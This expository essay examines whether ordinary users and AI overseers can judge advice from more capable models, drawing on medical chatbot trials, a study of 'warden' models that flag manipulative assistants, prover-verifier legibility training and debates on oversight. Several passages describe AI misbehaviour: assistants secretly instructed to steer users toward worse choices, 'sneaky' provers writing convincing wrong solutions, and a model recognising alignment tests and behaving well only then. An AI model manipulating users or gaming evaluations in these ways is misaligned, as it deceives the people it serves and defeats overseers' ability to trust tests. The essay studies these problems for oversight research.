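The raters in Jain's and Shi's experiments started from a question someone else had written. A person with a bad headache has to decide what to tell the chatbot, make sense of the reply, and choose between going to bed and calling an ambulance. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of the advice chatbots give patients, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

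### An Oxford trial with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people make such decisions. Between August and October 2024, they recruited 1,298 UK adults in groups that resembled the national population. Each person worked through up to two of ten written scenarios, imagining they were the patient. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Others involved gallstones, pneumonia, anaemia and the common cold. Every scenario also included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history.

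Participants said which health service they needed, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had revised each scenario until they all agreed on the right service. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers combined the four lists. Participants got credit if any condition they named was on the combined list.

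One group used the chatbot GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to the models.

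| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one when talking to a participant | Chose the right service, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using these models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it did so in at most about 48% of cases. No group using a chatbot differed significantly from the control group in choosing the right service, and participants as a whole chose correctly 43% of the time. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

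### The trial as a sandwiching experiment

Bean and colleagues designed their trial to test chatbots for patients, but it has most of the elements of Cotra's proposal to practise oversight on health advice. The model knows more than the user, and doctors withhold the answers until the end. The result is much worse than Bowman's, where people with an assistant outperformed both the assistant alone and people working alone.

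Only the question about conditions is a clear case of a model with more knowledge than its user. In choosing a service, the models alone were right 56.3% of the time on average, so someone who always followed their advice would still have gone to the wrong place almost half the time. Llama 3 alone was not significantly better at this than the people who used it.

The control group could also read what doctors had written for the public, which sandwiching forbids. The trial therefore compares two sources of advice and does not measure what people know unaided. A British reader already has good reason to trust the NHS website without assessing each page because, in Goldman's terms, an institution has vouched for it.

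The scoring may exaggerate how much worse the models performed with people than alone. A longer list of conditions is more likely to include a correct one, and participants named only 1.33 on average. But the control group was scored the same way and still did better than the people who used chatbots.

### Three ways to lose the right answer

The consultation could go wrong at three points. The user might leave out facts the model needed, the model might give wrong or mixed suggestions, or the user might fail to pick out the right suggestion and act on it. Only the last is a failure to judge a source. The first is a failure to ask, in the broad sense that the user hasn't given the adviser a question it can answer well.

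The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones. Several users mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem might be due to stress, which left the model little room to suggest anything else.

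Some errors came from the models. In two conversations, the model began with a correct answer but added wrong ones as the user gave more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, which in one conversation was "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling an incomplete American telephone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

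The first two failures can be hard to separate. Two people given the headache scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care, which was right because the scenario described bleeding around the brain. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, but they also note that only the second person mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Even without that important fact, the symptoms both users reported were alarming enough for a careful adviser to ask more, since the doctors' list for this scenario also included meningitis. A doctor would normally ask how a headache began, because patients often don't know that it matters.

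To see what users did with the models' suggestions, the researchers extracted every condition the models mentioned in the conversations. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions participants named at the end, 38.7% were on the list. Participants therefore chose only slightly better than they would have by picking at random from the models' suggestions.

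This looks like poor judgement, but some of it may have other causes. Some users may have accepted a correct suggestion and failed to write it down, and some models may have buried the right condition among others. When asked to justify their choices, two people cited signs of human-like conviction, and one of them wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Such signs are as weak as evidence of reliability here as the smooth delivery Goldman warned about.

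A few users did better. One, whose scenario described kidney stone pain, noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms, corrected it and reached the right conclusion. Another appears to have held back some symptoms on purpose, then used them to test the conditions the model suggested. This is a clever way for a novice to get some evidence about an adviser, since a correct diagnosis should account for symptoms the adviser hasn't heard about. It is risky with a real illness, though, because a withheld symptom might have changed the advice.

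### What a ready-made question hides

Most of the debate and consultancy experiments gave the judge a complete question and two possible answers, one of them correct. The first failure therefore could not occur, and the judge always saw the right answer. The experiments measured only the last step, which is sensible for a study of judgement, but they provide little evidence of how often people with a problem of their own reach the right answer.

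A rough calculation from Bean's figures shows how much each step matters. Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in 68.6% of conversations, compared with 94.9% when the models had the whole scenario. If users had recognised a right suggestion whenever they received one, 68.6% of them would have named a relevant condition, still 26 points below the models alone. Now suppose that users had told the models everything, but still carried over right suggestions at the same rate as in the trial, which was at most about half of the time. They would then have scored at most

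0.949 × (34.5 ÷ 68.6) = 0.477.

That is about 48%, roughly the upper bound on what the control group scored without a chatbot. The calculation assumes that every right answer came from the model, which is unlikely to be exactly true. But it suggests that neither better questions nor better judgement alone would have brought users close to what the models could do.

Chang's users had often lost right answers in the same way, by shortening or changing exam questions. Bean's participants also had the facts in writing, whereas a real patient has to notice symptoms as well as report them. But a real patient can answer follow-up questions about details a scenario leaves out, such as how the pain feels, and has a much stronger reason to be careful than someone paid £2.25 to take part.

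### Exam scores and simulated patients

Developers often test medical models with licensing exam questions or with a second model playing the patient. The trial checked whether either method would have predicted how people fared.

The exam test used 236 questions about the scenarios' conditions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with their users' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

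In the simulation, GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge and consulted the same three models about the same scenarios, in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right service 57.3% of the time. They did considerably better than people, especially at naming conditions. They also behaved far more uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or none did.

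The simulation was too optimistic overall, and it was also little help in identifying the scenarios where people would struggle. When simulated patients were 10 points better at choosing a service on one scenario than on another, people were only about 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they are a reason for caution about using one model to stand in for people when testing another. The stand-in may communicate in ways that the model under test handles unusually well.

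### Whether newer chatbots have closed the gap

The three models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time on these scenarios, so more medical knowledge would have helped little. A newer model would have to help mainly by getting the relevant facts from users and making its advice easier to use. In *SymptomAI*, Google researchers (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested the first of these. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five chatbots based on Gemini. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

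The researchers could check the result only for the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a health professional. A panel of doctors assessed 517 of these cases, counting a list as correct if the diagnosis was among its first five entries. On average, accuracy was 27.6% higher for the chatbots that interviewed the user than for the one that did not. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the chatbot that followed the standard questions doctors learn (77.5%) and the one that chose its own (72.1%, p = 0.235).

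This is good evidence, from people with real symptoms, that a chatbot can reduce the first failure. It doesn't show whether a chatbot can reduce the last one, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list and not what the user concluded from it. Bean's participants had trouble choosing among two or three suggestions, and a list of five could be harder.

Other Google studies asked people what they thought of such chatbots. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss their own health questions with an ordinary version of Gemini and with one trained to ask for missing details. Without knowing which was which, participants rated the second more helpful and better suited to their situation. In October 2026, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* reported on a chatbot that helps people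 prepare to see a doctor. The study was offered to 5,960 American adults. The chatbot's users were more likely than users of a basic chatbot to feel prepared and confident about what to ask, and clinicians rated its conversations as more comprehensive. Preparing for a visit is a safer use, since a doctor makes the diagnosis.

Neither study measured whether people reached correct conclusions, and satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring that. In Bean's trial, participants who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, even though they were worse at naming a relevant condition.

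The models' advice about where to seek care is also still unreliable. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 30 scenarios, each in two versions, to compare the recommendations of OpenAI's consumer health product with doctors'. According to *CARE-Bench*, the product recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. No members of the public took part in the test, so the errors cannot have been caused by users leaving out facts.

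The 2026 results therefore don't show whether people make better decisions with newer chatbots than Bean's participants did. Two registered trials address that more directly. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 adults. Participants gave a diagnosis and chose a level of care, then consulted either a DeepSeek model or a search engine and answered again. Comparing the two sets of answers can show how often the chatbot corrects a mistake and how often it causes one. The university completed the trial in July 2025, but the registry entry has no results.

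*Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, a Lahore University of Management Sciences study that began recruiting in July 2026, will have 220 participants use either ordinary GPT-4o or a version that must ask questions first and then set out the possible conditions, how likely each one is, and where to seek care. Both groups use the same model, so any difference between them should come from the way it communicates. But the new version changes both the questions and the way the answer is presented, so a higher score would not by itself show which change had helped. To find out, the researchers would need to count, as Bean's team did, how often the right condition came up and how often the user then adopted it.

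## Giving ordinary users the overseer's tools

The chatbot users in Bean's trial had to judge its advice without help. An overseer could have a second model check the advice for problems, or train the original model to write answers that are easier to check. Some oversight methods have already helped members of the public in experiments. Showing Jain's raters quotations without a verdict made them more accurate, and debates improved people's judgements of claims about COVID-19. But in those studies the researchers chose the statements and laid out the material. Someone consulting an assistant about their own decision needs help that works during an ordinary conversation.

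### A second AI that watches the conversation

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tests a warden, a second AI that reads a user's conversation with an assistant. After each of the assistant's messages, the warden either stays silent or sends the user a private note of two or three sentences. It can't see the assistant's private reasoning or block its messages, and the user may ignore the notes.

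The 120 participants came from Prolific, and each made four decisions while talking to an AI assistant. The assistant was honest for two of them, picked at random. For the other two, it had instructions to steer the person towards a particular choice, usually a worse one for them. Some participants had a warden for all four decisions, and the rest had none. The assistant was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

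People chose the option the manipulative assistant was steering them toward in 65.4% of decisions without a warden and 30.4% with one. The first figure may overstate the assistant's influence, because some people would have chosen that option anyway and no group decided without an AI. The difference between the two figures is better evidence, since both groups faced the same decisions.

| Decision | The assistant's hidden goal | Fall in its success with a warden | Effect of the warden when the assistant was honest |
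|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring one of two candidates | The weaker candidate | 19 points | It often mistook a discussion of trade-offs for steering |
| Giving a coding assistant access to files | Access to the whole home directory | 39 points | Users tended to share single files instead of a folder |
| Choosing a strategy to present to a board | The riskier strategy | 38 points | Users more often made the better choice |
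| Investing in one of three funds | A fund with a high broker's fee | 45 points | Some users worried more about the worst case |

The fall in the hiring decision could be due to chance. An honest consultant also points out a candidate's weaknesses, which probably made it hard for the warden to tell the two kinds of assistant apart.

When the assistant was honest, people who had a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often on average. Part of that loss may be harmless, because users in the file-access task usually found a narrower way to give the assistant what it needed, such as pasting in the relevant text.

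Whether a warden is worth having depends on how many assistants are manipulative. Suppose that a share s of them are, and that being manipulated costs the user as much as wrongly rejecting good advice. The warden then does more good than harm if

35.0 × s > 8.6 × (1 − s),

which requires s to be above about 20%. Few people would keep using assistants that tried to manipulate them so often. But if a manipulated decision does ten times as much damage as an overcautious one, the threshold falls to about 2.4%. This favours using a warden for decisions that could be very costly, such as giving an AI access to all of one's files, over leaving it on for every conversation.

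Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of simulated conversations about 14 kinds of decision, with an AI model in the user's place. Wardens reduced the manipulative assistants' success from 34.7% to 12.3%, but they also reduced good decisions with honest assistants by 14.8 points. Even wardens no stronger than the simulated user brought the manipulators' success down to 13.5%, compared with 10.8% for wardens as strong as the manipulator.

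That is also encouraging for overseers, who want a weak model they trust to monitor a stronger one. But the simulated users followed the warden's advice about manipulative assistants more closely than people did. Each model playing the user also made much the same decision every time, as Bean's simulated patients had. The researchers recommend using the simulation to compare warden designs, but not to estimate how easily people are misled.

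The human participants could see the candidates' profiles or the funds' odds, an advantage that patients often lack. One note told an investor to stick to their own calculation of the expected return, but Bean's participants had no such calculation to go back to. A warden might notice a chatbot pressing someone to accept a treatment, but it would need medical knowledge to notice the chatbot's honest mistake about the treatment.

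Nobody had trained the assistant to get past the warden, either. Several of the AI judges in earlier experiments became much less reliable once a model was trained against them, and the same could happen to a warden that many people used.

### Answers written for a weaker checker

Developers can also make the assistant's own answers easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) first gives evidence that ordinary training can make them harder to check. OpenAI researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

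To prevent this, the researchers trained a large model, the prover, together with a small one, the verifier, which estimates whether a solution is correct. The prover plays two roles. In both, its reward is highest for solutions that convince the verifier, but these must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the "sneaky" role. The researchers then trained a new verifier on solutions from both roles and repeated the process. As the verifier became harder to fool, the helpful prover had to write solutions that even a weak model could recognise as correct.

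The researchers then gave 75 contractors a balanced mixture of right and wrong solutions, with 45 seconds to judge each one. Over successive rounds of training, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and considerably more likely to be correct.

This is nearly the opposite of what happened in Wen's experiments, where training made wrong answers more convincing. A likely reason is that the prover's reward depended on both the known answer and the verifier's approval. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded approval alone, people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. But that result comes from a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it. In the same pilot, people also seemed to get worse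 at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes as training went on.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover was about 60% accurate, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correct answers. Researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. A user who accepts every answer would do better with the model whose solutions are hard to read. The readable model is useful to someone who will check its solutions and has an alternative when one looks wrong. An overseer can ask for another solution or send the problem to an expert, but a user who needs an answer tonight may not be able to do either.

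Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by splitting the work between two models. One learns to solve the problems, and the other, the translator, rewrites its solutions so that a small verifier can check them. On a set of school mathematics problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single model trained in roughly the original way scored 22.3%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this model could not reason before writing its solution, which might explain much of its poor score.

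Translation made the solutions shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could judge them more accurately. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, whether it was right or wrong, so about 43% of the translated solutions were wrong. Clearer writing might expose these mistakes or make them more believable, and only a test with people could show which.

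Both studies used school mathematics with known answers. Most adults could check such a solution if they had more than 45 seconds, so the raters mainly lacked time. Clearer writing may help a patient less, because a patient also lacks the knowledge to check the facts.

### From oversight research to products

After testing step-by-step checking with human participants, Ought built Elicit, an AI research assistant that helps people review scientific literature. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, Ought's team described Elicit as based on supervising how a system reasons, not only its results. To find out whether a trial used a placebo, for example, such a system can look for paragraphs that might mention one and then ask a model about each. The user can check a short passage more easily than a verdict on the whole trial.

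In September 2023, Ought made Elicit a separate public benefit corporation, transferred most of its staff to it and sold it the intellectual property (Ought, 2023). Elicit kept Ought's mission of using machine learning to help people find good answers. Ought's experiments had not shown that step-by-step checking was reliable, so Elicit's origin in oversight research isn't evidence that it makes users more accurate. Elicit's users can open the scientific papers, which should give them an advantage over the judges in those experiments, who could not read the reviews they were asked about.

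Other companies now sell assistants in which one model reviews another's work. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* that some business leaders do this themselves, using one AI to check what another has produced.

In March 2026, Microsoft added two such features to Researcher, the part of its office assistant Copilot that writes long reports. With Critique, OpenAI's GPT writes a draft and Anthropic's Claude revises it before the user sees it. With Council, GPT and Claude each write a full report, and the user receives both reports and another model's summary of where they agree and disagree.

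Microsoft's announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), reports Critique's results on 100 research tasks, judged by GPT-5.2. The headline result is a 7.0-point lead over a Perplexity product, which doesn't show how much the second model contributed. Compared with the single-model version of Researcher, Critique raised scores for breadth and depth by 3.33 points, presentation by 3.04 and factual accuracy by 2.58. A lay reader can see that a report is better organised, but often can't tell whether it is more accurate. If better presentation makes readers trust the report more than the gain in accuracy justifies, they may be more likely to accept its remaining mistakes.

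Revision may also remove contradictions that help readers notice mistakes. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies than when there was no explanation. If a reviewing model removes an inconsistency without correcting the underlying error, the report looks better but the error is harder to notice. Council at least shows the reader that two models disagree.

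In April 2026, GitHub introduced a reviewing model for programmers called Rubber Duck. When Claude is writing the code, Rubber Duck uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to review its plans, code and tests. Copilot takes the criticism into account before it continues (GitHub 2026). The programmer can ask for a review at any time and see what changed as a result. In one case, Rubber Duck found a loop that kept overwriting its own results, which would have dropped three of four categories from every search without an error message.

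On a set of difficult programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Rubber Duck closed about three-quarters of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. GitHub argues that a model reviewing its own work has the same blind spots it had when writing, and that a model from another company is more likely to notice something new. That is plausible, but the reviewer, GPT-5.4, is also a capable programmer, so this result doesn't show how much of the gain came from its different training and how much came from adding a second capable model.

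Neither company's announcement reports a test of whether users make better decisions with these features. The benchmarks measure the models' combined output. That output is most of what matters for Critique and Rubber Duck, because the criticism goes to the models and the user does not have to judge it. It matters less for Council, because the user has to choose between two reports, and benchmarks of the reports cannot measure how well people choose.

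### What users need for these tools to work

Participants in the warden study could rely on the researchers to run the warden in the participants' interest, but ordinary users would depend on whoever supplied it. A broker who provided both the assistant and the warden would have little reason to let the warden warn customers about the broker's fees. Goldman's advice to consider an expert's interests therefore also applies to the checker. At work, the employer also has some control, because Microsoft requires an administrator to allow Anthropic's models before staff can use Critique.

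A warden has to read the whole conversation, which may include details of someone's health or finances. To protect privacy, Wachowiak and colleagues suggest running the warden on the user's own device. This could be practical, since one of the best wardens in their simulations was Gemma 3 4B, an open model small enough for many laptops. Running it locally would also make the user less dependent on the company that supplies the assistant. But the warden could still be biased, for example by treating some people's values as more suspect than others'.

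The checker also has to avoid making the same mistakes as the assistant. In the warden study, both models came from Google, but this probably did little harm because the bad advice came from an instruction that only the assistant had received. Ordinary errors, however, can come from false beliefs that both models share. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and a checker flags 8 of the wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones. The user sees 17 warnings, 8 of them justified. If the checker shares half of the assistant's mistakes and catches only 4, the user sees 13 warnings, fewer than a third of them justified.

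An overseer can get more reliable warnings from the same checker by using it on harder cases, where more of the answers are wrong. If the checker flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, and 40 of 100 answers are wrong, it gives 32 justified warnings and 6 false ones. When a person asks a good assistant everyday questions, a much larger share of the warnings will be false, and the person may learn to ignore warnings altogether.

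Users also have less time than overseers. A company can pay people to run the hundreds of checks that some methods with proven error bounds require, but someone deciding whether to go to hospital cannot wait for them. A warden's short notes suit such a person better than Council's two full reports. Jain's raters gained nothing from two long opposing reports. Council's summary saves time, but a user who reads only it has to trust a third model to have described the disagreement correctly.

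It is also unclear how well users can tell good warnings from bad ones. McAleese's contractors could remove a critic's false alarms, but they were experienced programmers. In the study by Xu and colleagues, when the model was wrong, people who saw its two most likely answers chose an incorrect one more than half the time.

A warning is easier to judge if it gives a reason the user can check. Someone using a coding assistant can see whether the assistant has asked for one folder or the whole home directory, but cannot easily check a claim about its motives. In the warden simulations, manipulative assistants succeeded 23 points less often when the warden explained its concerns than when it could send only a fixed notice of risk. Wachowiak and colleagues have not yet tested this with people.

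Their participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average, but this doesn't show whether they trusted it more when it was right. They might have produced the main result just by following its notes without thinking. In the simulations, wardens sent more than twice as many high-risk warnings about manipulative assistants as about honest ones, so a user who obeyed every such warning would have rejected bad advice more often than good. A direct test would be to give people both correct and mistaken warnings about similar advice and count how often they followed each.

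## How far an overseer resembles a lay user

Ordinary users can use some of an overseer's tools, but most research with non-expert judges aims to inform oversight rather than to help those users. Researchers watch people struggle with questions about law or medicine, then draw conclusions about companies that must supervise systems more capable than any person. Those conclusions apply only to the extent that the two situations are alike.

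### The overseer as an ignorant client

The case for comparing an overseer to a lay user is that an overseer's powers depend on recognizing mistakes. A developer can retrain a model that makes dangerous mistakes, but only after someone has noticed them. Likewise, a patient who could reprogram their doctor would gain little if they couldn't tell good advice from bad.

Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, applies this to the popular plan of having AI systems work out how to make more powerful ones do what people intend. He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains at length that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks people who hand alignment research to an AI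 would be in the client's position, understanding too little to know what to ask for.

Wentworth gives an example in which someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and finds no sign of deception, because the model is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss decides that they can trust the answer, although it has nothing to do with what the action would cause. Wentworth expects real failures to be subtler than this. He also expects trial and error not to help, because clients can't correct failures they don't know about.

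Wentworth had made a similar objection when Cotra proposed sandwiching. His example of a sandwiching problem was getting a business owner who doesn't know the law and a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants to write as good a contract as an owner who is also a legal expert. People have faced this problem for centuries, and Wentworth thinks the expert owner would still usually get the better contract. In technology companies, he had seen product designers who could program do much better than those who relied on an engineer. He gave an 80% chance that nobody could solve sandwiching in a way that works across fields without a major conceptual advance.

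A large budget doesn't remove the difficulty. In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, Wentworth supposes there is probably some way for Jeff Bezos to cure cancer within five years by spending a billion dollars. Even if somebody knows what it is, Bezos can't tell that person from the thousands who wrongly claim to know, some of them sincerely.

This is an argument from experience, and nobody has measured how much worse the non-expert's contracts are. A non-expert can also do worse than an expert client and still get something useful. Wentworth accepts that mediocre results are more common than complete failures, partly because people often buy standard products, such as a simple will, and partly because experts can sometimes tell when other experts are doing a bad job. In reply to his objection, Cotra said that researchers had made little effort on the problem so far and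 did not know whether it was fairly easy or very hard.

### Whether novices can use Goldman's criteria

Wentworth's clients can't identify the right expert. Goldman proposed five sources of evidence that might help them, but Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that using any of these sources takes expertise in the cases that matter.

Agreement among experts is evidence only if they reached their views independently enough. Scientists routinely and rightly rely on one another. A biologist, for example, accepts much of evolutionary theory on trust and ignores lines of research that colleagues have abandoned. How much of this reliance is healthy varies from field to field, and an outsider who hears a dissenter complain of "groupthink" can't tell whether the complaint is fair.

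Track records have a similar weakness. A driver whose new brake pads work well can tell that the mechanic knows how to fit them, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Experts may also disagree about past outcomes. Levy cites estimates that the 2008 recession led to at least 10,000 extra suicides and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths, but also evidence that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions.

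Experts who judge questions outside their own field, a practice philosophers call "epistemic trespassing", are usually unreliable, and Levy sees no reason to expect more from a novice who has no field at all. In his view, people do use Goldman's criteria, but only to extend trust they already have. A person who trusts a university will trust its graduates, but someone who starts by trusting a bad source can check credentials just as carefully and end up believing the wrong people. Levy would therefore try to change novices' surroundings instead of looking for better advice to give them, so that reliable sources are easier to find and widely trusted institutions endorse well-tested claims. He compares this to the rules and trade associations that arose when buyers no longer knew sellers personally.

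Much as with the brake pads, an overseer can see that a model's change to a program lets the program pass its tests, but can't so easily see whether the change was needed. Levy's account also fits nested oversight. Each step in the chain of models extends trust, so the whole chain depends on the first model deserving that trust.

Levy's conclusion is harder to reconcile with the debates about hidden stories. Those judges had no reason to trust either debater, yet they picked the right answer well over 80% of the time in the best experiments. They were partly trusting software that verified the quotations, but they still had to decide which debater had the better case. Levy is mainly concerned with long public disputes, such as the one over climate change, where sophisticated opponents work to make every criterion hard to apply. He notes that disputes tend not to last when a simple look at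 the record could settle them. An overseer can create such a record by giving a model new questions with known answers.

### What each of them can do

That is one of several ways in which an overseer differs from a client. A business owner can't erase a lawyer's memory, consult a hundred copies of the same lawyer or decide what the lawyer will find rewarding. But an overseer of a superhuman system would lack some things that ordinary people depend on.

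| | Lay user | Overseer of a superhuman system |
|---|---|---|
| Asking again | Can start a new conversation | Can question thousands of separate copies, changing one detail at a time |
| Incentives | Can choose another adviser | Decides what training rewards |
| Track record | Relies on experience and reputation | Can set tests with known answers |
| The adviser's thinking | Sees only what the adviser reveals | Can inspect the model's internal workings |
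| A human second opinion | Can often get one | May find nobody who knows enough |
| Institutions | Can rely on licences, regulators and courts | Has few to rely on, and their staff may know no more than the overseer |
| Declining the advice | Can usually do so cheaply | Gives up the work the system was meant to do |

Separate copies can make up for a real lack of ability. Suppose a colour-blind overseer can't tell red from green, and a model says two otherwise identical balls are different colours. The overseer hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks the model whether they have changed places. If the balls look identical to the model too, it can only guess, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. After ten right answers, the overseer has good reason to believe that the balls differ, although they still look the same to the overseer.

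Complexity theory makes this idea precise. A judge with limited computing power can verify answers to problems in PSPACE by questioning one all-powerful adviser. An ideal debate can settle the same class of problems. If the judge can question two such advisers who can't communicate with each other, it can verify answers to problems in NEXPTIME. Researchers believe this class is much larger, and it includes problems whose written proofs would be far too long to read. The result holds even if the advisers agreed on a strategy beforehand, which matters because copies of a model share all their training.

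These results apply to exactly defined computations. Randomized checks can't show whether a drug is safe or a contract suits a business, and copies of an AI that agree about such a question may share the same mistake.

The best reply to Wentworth's examples is that an overseer controls the incentives. A second lawyer hired to criticise the first still has their own career and interests, but an overseer can train a critic that is rewarded only for finding faults. In Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment, a critic of this kind kept the judge reliable for much longer.

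The power to train the model can also leave an overseer worse off than a client. If a business owner praises a bad contract, the lawyer is no less competent, because their skill comes from years of training and from other clients, courts and colleagues. An overseer who approves bad answers trains the model to give more of them, as happened in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

### What a lay user can fall back on

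A patient who distrusts a chatbot can call a doctor or check the National Health Service website, as some of the control group in Bean's trial did. In Levy's terms, people who use the website extend their trust in the health service to its advice on headaches.

This works because the people behind the website know more medicine than the reader. For a system that has surpassed all the experts, no such people exist. Outside evaluators could still catch a company that hid bad test results or had a financial reason to overlook them. But they would find it as hard as the company does to judge whether the system's most advanced work was right.

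A lay user and an overseer also give up different amounts by refusing. Someone unsure about laser eye surgery can keep wearing glasses. A developer can always refuse to use a model's research or to release the model, but then it loses most of what it built the model for, and a less careful competitor may go ahead. A user who accepts bad advice usually harms one person or a few, while an overseer who wrongly approves a system may expose everyone who uses it to harm.

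### Missing information and missing ability

Levy defines experts as people with far more evidence than others, far greater abilities, or both. Debate experiments that hide a story from the judge reproduce only the gap in evidence, which a debater can remedy by quoting the text.

Lacking ability is different from lacking evidence. In chess, a beginner and a grandmaster see the same board, so the grandmaster has no hidden evidence to reveal. The grandmaster can recommend a move and list the replies it prevents, but the beginner may not be able to tell whether the list leaves out the one reply that matters. Kenton's AI judges had similar trouble with logic puzzles, even though they could see the full puzzles.

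There is no sharp line between the two. Wentworth points out that someone may need to learn a series of intermediate ideas before understanding the one that matters. Given ten years, a beginner might learn to judge the grandmaster's move. In reply to Wentworth's contract example, the researcher Rohin Shah suggested that a business owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do as well as an expert. That would be too expensive in practice, but a very large team of AI copies of the owner might do the same by dividing up the work.

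Another participant in the discussion illustrated this with the choice of where to live. Given enough time, one person could visit every neighbourhood in hundreds of cities. Many copies of that person could do it sooner, with each copy checking one feature of one neighbourhood and others combining the reports. Wentworth saw no reason to expect a team of people who each think briefly to resemble one person who thinks for a long time. Shah agreed that he had been speaking loosely and that the team only needed to become as capable as an expert. Housing is a favourable example because safety and price are easy to check separately. Ought's experiments suggest that arguments can be much harder to divide, because judges who saw only one step sometimes missed what was wrong with the whole argument.

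Sandwiching with laypeople and doctors includes a difference in ability, but many laypeople could have acquired a doctor's ability. Nobody knows whether methods that work across that gap would also work across one that study could not close. In the games Engels and colleagues studied, overseers succeeded less often as the gap in general ability grew.

For now, a shortage of time may be the more urgent problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that the quantity of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before any of it is beyond an expert's understanding. If so, the experiments with hidden stories resemble an overseer's present situation more closely than the supervision of a superhuman system.

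### Tests that a model recognises

An overseer learns less from testing a model if the model can tell when it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), UK AISI reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of test cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

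Suppose that a developer sees a 10% chance that a model would misuse access to private files. The developer has a test that catches such a model 90% of the time and never fails a safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is unsafe falls to

(0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) = 0.011,

or about 1%. Now suppose that an unsafe model would recognise 96% of tests and behave well in all of those. The test would then catch it only 3.6% of the time, and a pass would leave the chance that it is unsafe at

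(0.10 × 0.964) ÷ (0.10 × 0.964 + 0.90) = 0.097.

The developer has learned almost nothing, and more tests of the same kind would help little if the model recognised those too.

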